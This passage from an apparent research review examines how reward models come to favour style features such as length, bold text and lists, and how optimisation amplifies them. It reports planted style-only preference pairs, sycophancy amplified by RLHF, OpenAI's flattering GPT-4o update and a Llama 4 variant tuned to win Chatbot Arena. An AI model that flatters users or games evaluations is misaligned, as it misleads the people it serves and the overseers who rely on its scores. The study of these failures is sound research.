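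A smaller search, *RewardExplainer* (2026), examined 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B and identified six likely biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. The 95% confidence figure in the ballet answer is an example of quantified uncertainty. A number may therefore raise a score where a verbal hedge lowers it, although the two findings come from different reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several more documented biases and warns that correcting one can redirect optimisation towards others.

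The table brings together the main measurements. Sizes in different rows are not comparable, because the tests used different scales.

| Feature | Direction | Size | Reward models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Rewarded, as people do | Wins 89.5% of pairs | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Bold text | Rewarded | Only one of seven formatting features favored on broad prompts | Skywork V2, Llama 8B (Wang and colleagues) |
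| Length | Rewarded | Wins 60.1% of pairs; 33.7% with people | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Padding in correct maths solutions | Rewarded by the older model, penalised by newer ones | +34 points; −8 to −25 points | One older, four newer (Fein and colleagues) |
| Vagueness | Rewarded | Wins about 61% of pairs | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
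| Jargon | Neutral, though people dislike it | Wins 47.5% of pairs; 20.9% with people | Four trained on Skywork v0.2 (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Verbal hedging | Penalised | −22.6 points of accuracy on average | One older, four newer (Fein and colleagues) |
| Familiarity to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewarded | Correlation of 0.18 to 0.37 | One older, four newer (Fein and colleagues) |
| Triple spaces | Rewarded on political questions | +0.41 reward | Skywork V2, Llama 8B (Wang and colleagues) |

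## Could something other than tie-breaking explain the taste for style?

Auditing a reward model shows which styles it prefers but not where the preference came from. It could come from raters' tie-breaking, but also from pairs in which one answer was clearly better, from the pretrained network, or from AI judges that supplied the labels. Some of the preference may be justified, because good presentation can help readers.

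If near-ties cause the preference for style, removing them from the training data should shrink the style weight. The most direct test would be to train one reward model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset without its near-ties, then compare their style weights. Two literature searches found no study that makes this comparison.

### Training on clear pairs only

One experiment comes close to testing this, but it leaves out near-ties. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by more than 1. They then tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except for bold text or a list, with 200 pairs for each feature. A reward model with no style preference would favor the formatted version about half of the time.

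| Training data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Clear pairs without bold text or lists (two runs) | 49.0%, 57.5% | 52.5%, 51.0% |
| The same, plus 0.7% style-only pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The first row suggests that a reward model can learn to prefer formatting without any near-ties, and the last row shows that it can also learn this from ties. The added pairs had identical content, and their labels always favored the formatted version. Adding at most about 500 such pairs raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

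However, these percentages show how often the formatted version scores higher, not by how much. When two answers have the same content, even a tiny bonus for lists decides the comparison, so near-ties could have made the bonus much larger without changing the first row much. The pairs were also classed as "clear" using only GPT-4's scores, which may reflect formatting too.

Singhal and colleagues tried something similar with length. They removed the pairs to which a reward model had given score gaps near zero and trained a new model on the rest. The link between length and confident predictions remained. But a reward model may also give a small gap to a pair whose real difference it can't detect, so the removed pairs were not necessarily near-ties. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted pairs by the gap between the two answers' rewards and trained 84 policies on different selections. Policies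 trained on pairs with small gaps had lower win rates, but the comparison did not measure style.

### Style that goes with quality

Clear pairs could teach style because better answers often have more of it. As the earlier analysis of correlation leakage showed, this correlation alone should not lead a reward model to give weight to style if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model on substance. One exception was when raters never make mistakes. Dropping near-ties moves a dataset towards that exception, because the remaining labels are more consistent. Clear pairs may therefore teach style most easily in filtered data like Zhang and colleagues'.

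If this explanation is right, the direction of the preference should depend on the task. Singhal and colleagues found this when they trained a reward model to judge harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the right answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for their helpfulness models.

More evidence comes from the experiment in which Wang and colleagues reweighted the Skywork training pairs to reduce reliance on style. On safety questions that deserved a full answer, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4% even when the answers matched in style. The researchers traced much of this drop to a small class of about 2,100 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Many of these were probably clear pairs that taught the model to prefer both helpful answers and long ones. Weights based on length alone lowered accuracy on RewardBench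 2 much more, which suggests that the longer answer often deserved to win.

A reward model can learn to prefer length when no rater has compared the answers. In RLCD, one of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, a language model wrote the preferred answers from ordinary prompts and the dispreferred ones from prompts that asked for unhelpful output. The scores of a reward model trained on this data correlated with length at 0.67. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation only to 0.62.

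*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines another kind of automatic label, which always favors the answer from the larger of two language models. When the models were Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, the favored answer was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a dataset built with OLMo 2, the favored answer was longer in only 55% of pairs.

These datasets show that reward models can learn to prefer style without raters who prefer it, but near-ties may still be necessary. If a large and a small model both answer correctly, the label still favors the large model's answer, and style may be the only consistent difference between the two. The labels then have the same effect as a rater who always breaks ties in one direction.

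Researchers could separate the two explanations by balancing style only among the clear pairs, then only among the near-ties. If tie-breaking is the main source of the preference for style, the preference should survive the first change and shrink after the second. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes 1,000 suitable pairs from Chatbot Arena, in which the voter chose the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting.

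### Inheritance from the pretrained network

A reward model starts as a language model, so its taste for style could come from there. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that values can be inherited this way. They had ten leading reward models score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed with the underlying language model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

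The researchers then trained reward models from both networks on identical preference data. The difference between the models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The two became close after roughly 100,000 preference pairs.

One of their results hints at preferences for style, though they did not measure these. When they compared the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma language model gave to each possible first token, the marker for bold text distinguished Gemma most strongly, ahead of "Love".

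In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer familiar answers. They had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models that shared a base model ranked answers from that model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other groups did. This held within each set of training data, but training on preference data made for Ai2's Tulu models also raised the rank of Tulu answers.

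Their benchmark also includes questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Among reward models trained on the same preference data, the best one built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B network scored 54.1 on these questions, while the best one built on its Instruct version scored 76.4. The starting network therefore seems to affect how a reward model treats equally good answers, although these answers differ in content, not layout.

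Inheritance explains less of the preference for lists. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues started from, already used many lists in its answers, yet the reward model built on it hardly preferred lists when the training pairs contained none. The result for bold text is less certain, because 57.5% of 200 pairs is about two standard errors above chance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which uses the same set-up, also reports that removing the formatted examples only partly reduced the bias, so some of the remaining bias could be inherited.

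In a rough comparison using the padded maths solutions of Fein and colleagues, training data changed the effect of length more than the starting network did, though the comparison covers only four models. The effect of padding varied by 6.4 points among the three Skywork V2 models, which share a training pipeline but have different starting networks. It differed by 17.5 points between the Ai2 and Skywork models that both start from Llama 3.1 8B but have different training data. Reward models built on Llama and DeBERTa also preferred Qwen2.5's style, so that preference does not follow lineage either.

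An experiment could settle whether the preference for style comes from tie-breaking or from the starting network. It would train several starting networks on the same pairs, once with the original labels on the near-ties and once with random labels. Random labels would shrink a preference that came from tie-breaking, whatever the network, but a preference inherited from the starting network would remain and would differ in size between networks.

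### Labels from AI judges

Language models label many preference datasets. Ai2's Tulu mixture, for example, contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, on pairs with identical content. It preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emoji in 86.8%, and the one with a list in 75.8%. In their comparison of preference datasets, GPT-4 favoured emoji and links, but people did not.

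On such pairs, an AI judge is a rater that breaks ties systematically and leans much more strongly than most people do. If people choose the bold version in 55% of near-ties, the figure used earlier for bullet points, then one near-tie labelled by GPT-4 Turbo adds as much to the expected majority for bold text as eight labelled by people.

AI judges are a rival explanation only to the extent that style also sways them when one answer is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this. It separates a judge's errors, which come from misjudging the content, from its biases, which come from features irrelevant to the task. Its benchmark adds such features to pairs of answers and counts changed verdicts only where the judge was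 originally right. A judge that used style only to break ties would rarely change its verdict when one answer was clearly better.

The judge's instructions may also matter. In AlpacaEval, a test of language models in which GPT-4 gives one overall verdict, preferred answers averaged 36% more words than rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, the difference was 13%. In Arena, where humans vote, it was 20%. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different questions and answers.

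*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same answers. A policy trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels that always favored the larger model's answer. Since labels based on model size can also favor length, this difference may understate the effect of GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

AI judges can't be the whole explanation, because human labels also teach a preference for length. WebGPT, which is human-labelled, produced the strongest correlation between length and score among Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. Researchers could measure how much human and AI labels each contribute to the preference, in ties and in clear cases, by having people and an AI judge label the same pairs of answers and sorting the pairs by how much the answers differ in substance.

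### When style counts as quality

Presentation can make an answer more useful, as numbered steps do in a recipe. A rater who picks the clearer of two answers with the same facts may therefore be choosing the more useful one, not breaking a tie. Calling such a preference spurious assumes that the style doesn't make the answer better. Zhou and colleagues' definition of bias depends on the same assumption, because someone must decide beforehand which features are irrelevant to the task.

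Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a narrower criterion. They accept that a reward model may respond to length, but hold that length should not change the reward when correctness stays the same. In particular, extra words should never make the model prefer a wrong answer. This criterion works well for maths problems with checkable answers, but less well for explanations, where a longer correct answer may teach the reader more.

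Researchers could find out whether formatting helps readers by measuring how well people use an answer, not just which answer they choose. They could give the same instructions to two groups, as a list to one and as paragraphs to the other, and compare the groups' mistakes and completion times. If lists helped people follow recipes but didn't help them understand a historical event, and raters still chose lists equally often for both, their choices on the historical questions would look like a habit.

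The evidence differs between features. The preferences for structured answers and for lists in how-to guides are consistent with a real benefit to readers. But in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly rejected the longer versions that reward models preferred, so benefit to readers explains the preference for length poorly. Reward models also favor triple spaces, which help nobody and seem unlikely to lead raters to settle ties in their favor, so this preference may be an accident of how the network generalises.

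### How much can near-ties explain?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the preference for style comes from near-ties, and the share probably differs between features and datasets. In AI-labelled data, pairs in which one answer was clearly better were enough to produce a consistent preference for bold text and lists, though near-ties may have strengthened it.

The case for near-ties is stronger for length in human-labelled data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in WebGPT, the correlation between length and score went from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing a dataset of technical questions also removed the correlation, but accuracy was still 61.9%. The WebGPT model had apparently learned little except length, as we would expect if raters had found most pairs nearly tied and often chosen the longer answer. However,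 the pattern would be the same if raters saw differences in substance that the network could not detect, and balancing also left fewer pairs to learn from.

Researchers could estimate how much of the taste for style comes from tie-breaking with existing data, since HelpSteer2-Preference records how strongly annotators preferred each answer. They could train one reward model on all the pairs, one on only the pairs with strong preferences, and one on a random sample the same size as the strong-preference set. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of removing near-ties from the effect of training on less data. Researchers could then measure each model's style bonus with counterfactual pairs, which differ only in style, and compare it with the score gap between good and bad answers.

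## How does optimisation turn a slight preference into a habit?

In the earlier example with 70% ties, the reward model gives style a bonus of 0.535, so a styled answer has only a 63% chance of beating an equally good plain one. But a policy trained hard against this reward can end up using the style in nearly every answer, because the odds of the policy producing an answer grow exponentially with that answer's reward.

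### The reweighting formula

KL-regularised optimisation has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting model and π(y) its probability under the policy. The objective is

Σ π(y)·r(y) − (1/η) Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles this constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

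r(y) − (1/η)·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + η·r(y) plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The optimal policy is therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(η × r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer earns d more than another, optimisation multiplies its odds against the other by exp(ηd).

Suppose the starting model uses a style in 20% of its answers, using it adds 0.535 to the reward, and the rest of the reward is unrelated to style. The odds of a styled answer start at 0.25, and optimisation changes them to 0.25 × exp(0.535η).

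| Optimisation pressure η | Odds multiplied by | Styled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 5 | 14.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 211 | 98% |

The rest of the reward does not affect this calculation, because styled and plain answers are equally good and selecting for substance favors neither group. The policy can therefore improve in substance while almost all of its answers become styled.

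A common style can also spread sooner than a rare improvement that raises the reward far more. In the same example, a clear difference in substance adds 2.31 to the reward. If one answer in 1,000 has that advantage, such answers become the majority at η = 3.0. Style adds less than a quarter as much, but styled answers become the majority at η = 2.6 because the starting model already produces so many of them.

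The last row of the table is not an extreme setting, because both DPO experiments later in this section used a penalty weight (1/η) of 0.1, or η = 10. However, the formula describes the result of training to completion, and real runs usually stop earlier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how much reward varies between answers.

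### Why the policy does not match the raters

If raters choose the bulleted answer in 55% of near-ties, the reward model learns to give bullets a bonus of 0.2. If the starting model uses bullets in half of its answers, the optimal policy uses them in 55% at η = 1, matching the raters' rate, and in 88% at η = 10.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a match like the one at η = 1 is unusual because it also requires a starting model that gives the competing answers equal probability. Otherwise the policy departs from the raters' proportions, even if the reward model represents them perfectly. With no penalty, a 51% to 49% preference produces a policy that always gives the majority's answer.

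They propose a different penalty, which rewards varied output and makes the optimal policy reproduce the raters' proportions. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced their measure of the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The penalty is meant to stop optimisation from amplifying a slight preference, but it would not remove the preference itself. Even a perfect match would leave the policy using bullets 55% of the time in the example above.

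*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) also traces the loss of variety to the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. When the penalty is weak or several answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a few answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward is enough to make a policy settle on a few of many comparably good outcomes. Better exploration would therefore not fully solve the problem.

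### Best-of-N uses only the ranking

In best-of-N, the number of samples plays the role of η. If style is the only difference that the reward model detects, the selected answer is styled whenever at least one of the N samples is:

styled share = 1 − 0.8^N

Best-of-N raises the styled share from 20% to 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. The size of the bonus does not matter here, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the samples. A bonus of 0.01 would also give 97% at N = 16, whereas KL-regularised optimisation at η = 10 with the same bonus would raise the share to only 22%.

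The size of the bonus matters once the answers differ in other ways. If the rest of the reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.535 raises the styled share to about 29% at N = 4 and 38% at N = 16. Best-of-N therefore amplifies style much faster when the samples are nearly tied than when their quality varies.

How often the styled version wins is therefore a good guide to best-of-N on near-ties, but a poor guide to training with a KL penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that length can also distort the sizes of rewards without changing which answer ranks higher. Accuracy tests would miss this distortion, but it would still affect a policy trained with a KL penalty.

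### Which behaviors grow?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the calculation to any behavior. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. They prove that under the optimal policy

change in the behavior's share = Cov(g, exp(η × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(η × r) over the same answers. (The paper writes β for what is here called η.) A behavior grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. The same result in another form is

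change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behavior, m₁ is the average of exp(η × r) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting model always or never shows the behavior, so optimisation cannot spread a style that the starting model never uses.

At low pressure, exp(η × r) is close to a straight line, and a behavior becomes more common if answers that show it receive higher rewards on average. At high pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the averages of exp(η × r), so a behavior with a higher average reward can become less common. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers agree with a user's mistake and always receive a reward of 1. The other half correct the mistake, and 99% of these receive 0 while 1% receive 5. Agreement has a much higher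 average reward, and at η = 0.5 its share rises from 50% to 60%. At η = 2 its share falls to 3%, because the few corrections that receive 5 dominate the averages.

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result:

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. As N grows, the outcome depends more and more on the top of the ranking.

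### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The direction at low pressure depends on the difference in average reward between answers with and without the behavior. To trace this gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behavior and the other does not. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters choose the answer with the behavior, and the average covers mixed pairs drawn from the starting model's answers. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and can assign any score to any answer, B equals the reward gap.

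B averages log-odds, so lopsided pairs count for much more than near-ties. A near-tie in which raters choose the styled answer 55% of the time contributes 0.2. A pair in which they choose it 10% of the time contributes −2.2, which offsets 11 such near-ties. A behavior can therefore win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average reward. But if style is unrelated to substance, the styled answer is better in half of the lopsided pairs and worse in the other half, so their contributions cancel and only the slight preference for style in the near-ties remains.

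In the earlier example with 70% ties, this leaves B = 0.7 × 0.62, or 0.43. The fitted style bonus was 0.535 instead, because those raters followed Tversky's rule and no set of scores can reproduce their choices exactly. For such raters, the paper's guarantee of a positive reward gap holds only if B exceeds a limit that grows with the reward model's errors. Here B is below the limit of about 0.52, so the guarantee does not apply, even though the gap is positive.

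### A test on agreement with the user

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to correct them. Three public reward models, all trained on human choices, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

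The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different language model that had no preference training. The share of agreeing answers rose with N on the prompts where agreement had earned more reward and fell on the others. The reward gap measured on one model's answers therefore predicted the direction of change in another's, as the theory implies.

A version of the second model trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method, was more sycophantic than its starting point. However, this comparison pooled all the prompts, so it does not test whether the reward gap predicts the direction of the change.

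Style may explain part of the reward gap that the researchers attribute to agreement. The instructions to agree probably also produced a more encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop a behavior from growing, which is to subtract (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that shows it. If style earns a fixed bonus of 0.535, this penalty is exactly 0.535 at any η. Applying it requires a program that reliably detects the behavior, which is easy for bullet points but hard for agreement because agreement can be implicit.

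### When the reward favors typical wording

A preference for typical wording has a special effect because it rewards what the starting model already tends to write. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues put their model of the reward, with its weight α on typicality, into the reweighting formula. If the base model that measures typicality is also the starting model, this gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(η × true quality), with γ = 1 + ηα

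When answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so the policy is the starting model with every probability raised to the power γ and rescaled. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the most likely answers gain probability while the rest lose it, as happens when someone lowers a model's sampling temperature. For example, suppose a model tells one of two equally good jokes, choosing the more typical one 60% of the time. At γ = 3 it tells that joke 77% of the time, and at γ = 10, 98% of the time.

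The α of 0.57 estimated from helpfulness ratings has to be rescaled before it is used in this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the rescaled α is 0.0057. At η = 10, this gives a γ of about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that results from using 0.57 directly.

The pull towards typical wording can still be strong, because the total probabilities of long answers differ enormously. The 59% chance reported earlier for an answer one standard deviation more typical corresponds to odds of about 1.42 to 1. A policy optimised for this preference at η = 10 would multiply such an answer's odds by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33.

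Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied the poems from Ai2's 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 were at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4% on a scale from 0 to 100%. Supervised training on example answers caused the larger drop, to 20.8%, and DPO then roughly halved the score to 10.8%. The second drop need not come from a preference for typical wording, since optimising any reward can concentrate the policy on fewer answers. The DPO model recovered some of the variety, scoring about 30%, when the prompt asked for several poems along with their probabilities.

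### A planted preference, from data to policy

*From Lists to Emojis* follows a known preference from the training data to the policy. In the first stage, the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues added a few style-only pairs to clear pairs without bold text or lists, and varied how many they added. Each percentage below comes from a separately trained reward model, except the two in the top row, which come from the same model.

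| Planted pairs of the given kind | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Most of the increase for lists was already there at 0.14%, which is at most about 100 pairs. Bold text needed more examples.

They then trained a reward model on both kinds of planted pairs and used it to pick the best of N answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. As N grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These modest increases suggest that the answers also differed in other ways that affected their scores.

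They then trained the same language model with DPO. The model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. Bold text and lists became more common under all four reward models tested, including the one without planted pairs. That reward model was almost neutral towards lists when the content was identical. The covariance theorem suggests that lists may have spread because the answers containing them scored higher for another reason, such as more detail.

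Llama 3 8B Instruct already uses a lot of formatting, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of Llama 3 8B that had only supervised training. The reward model again had both planted preferences.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

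The one-round and three-round versions used the same total number of prompts. In the three-round version, the current policy wrote new answers for each round, and the reward model labelled them. This policy also became the new starting model for the KL penalty, so the reward's effect accumulates across rounds. After k complete rounds, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(kη × r(y)). In the example that starts with 20% styled answers, three rounds at η = 1 would raise the share to 30%, 42% and then 55%.

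New answers also help a rare style to spread. If a model uses bold text in 0.4% of its answers, five samples will include a bold one for only about 2% of prompts. If it uses bold text in 4.2% of its answers, that share rises to 19%, so DPO has many more pairs to learn the preference from.

Bold text can spread this far without planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report that another team's multi-round DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. That model had the same starting model, but its reward model was trained on a larger collection of preference data.

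The formatted policies also did better on AlpacaEval, where the three-round model's length-corrected win rate was 33.1%, up from 10.2% for the starting model. Its score on grade-school maths rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect style, since the benchmark's judge, GPT-4, favours formatting.

### Length, paragraphs and bold text after DPO

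In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured style before and after DPO without planting anything. Three public reward models of different sizes each labelled answers to about 60,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on each set of labels. The table gives averages per answer on a standard set of test questions. Each bold phrase normally has two markers.

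| Labels from | Length in characters | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 1,323 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| GRM (2B) | 1,538 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 1,612 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| INF (70B) | 1,669 | 8.1 | 19.8 |

Answers became 16 to 26% longer and contained 26 to 43% more bold markers, while paragraph breaks increased much less. Answers to the AlpacaEval prompts also got longer, by 18 to 28% for Gemma and by 11 to 20% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The trained models also won more AlpacaEval comparisons, so some of the extra text may have been useful.

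For bold text, the labels fit the outcome. When the two answers in a training pair had different amounts of bold text, the reward models preferred the one with more in 65 to 67% of cases.

The results for length fit this pattern less well. The 70B reward model preferred the longer answer in only 50.8% of pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels wrote the longest answers of the three policies. In another run, Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the FsfairX scores, so that the longer answer won only 41% of the time. The policy still wrote slightly longer answers than before training, at 1,346 characters.

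DPO itself may therefore add length. According to earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the reward implicit in a DPO policy is only weakly related to length on the training pairs, but substantially related to it on the policy's own answers. The length gap between preferred and rejected answers may also have been larger when the preferred answer was the longer one, which would not show up in a count of wins.

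Exclamation marks hardly spread. The 2B and 70B reward models preferred the answer with more of them in 65 to 68% of the pairs where the numbers differed. But the average per answer rose only from 0.42 to 0.50 with the 2B model's labels, and fell to 0.39 with the 70B model's. Gemma rarely used exclamation marks to begin with, so few pairs could have taught it to use more.

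## Has this been seen in released products?

Three well-documented cases involve models the public has used: ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, and a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. No developer traced the habit all the way back to raters' choices between near-tied answers. Each case shows part of how a preference ends up in a product, and research on words that chatbots overuse explains some of the rest.

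### Goblins in ChatGPT

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when it grew larger and was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

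The standing instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which partly explains this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those with creature words to those without, on the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Counterfactual pairs, identical except for the creature word, would show how much of the difference in score came from the word itself.

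The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. One would expect similar proportional growth if training had raised the log-odds of these words by about the same amount in both settings.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Answers with the tic became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and this made the model even more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward as well as from the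 fine-tuning data.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

The case shows that training can amplify a style feature that is consistently rewarded. OpenAI calls the reward one of many "small incentives", though it also describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high". OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human choices between near-tied answers, or whether people, a language model or fixed rules supplied the scores. The case is therefore evidence about what happens after a reward favors a style, but not about how rewards come to favor one. It also shows why such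 habits are easy to miss. A single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and no drop in test scores alerted the developers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

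In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift.

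Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 from a flattering answer and the user-feedback reward adds 0.5. Flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.22 when the primary reward has 90% of the weight, but raises it by 0.02 when that weight falls to 60%. Optimisation would then start to encourage flattery instead of suppressing it, even though neither reward had changed.

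OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the results can have the same bias as the feedback used in training. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch based on the users' response.

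In this case, users' ratings fed a reward that probably helped make the product more sycophantic. But users give a thumbs-up to one answer at a time, so they have no tie to break. The failures also went beyond style, since an answer that encourages someone to act impulsively is worse in substance. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

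### The Llama 4 variant on Chatbot Arena

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, putting it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta released a different version to the public, and that Meta's own materials described the tested one as "optimized for conversationality". Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

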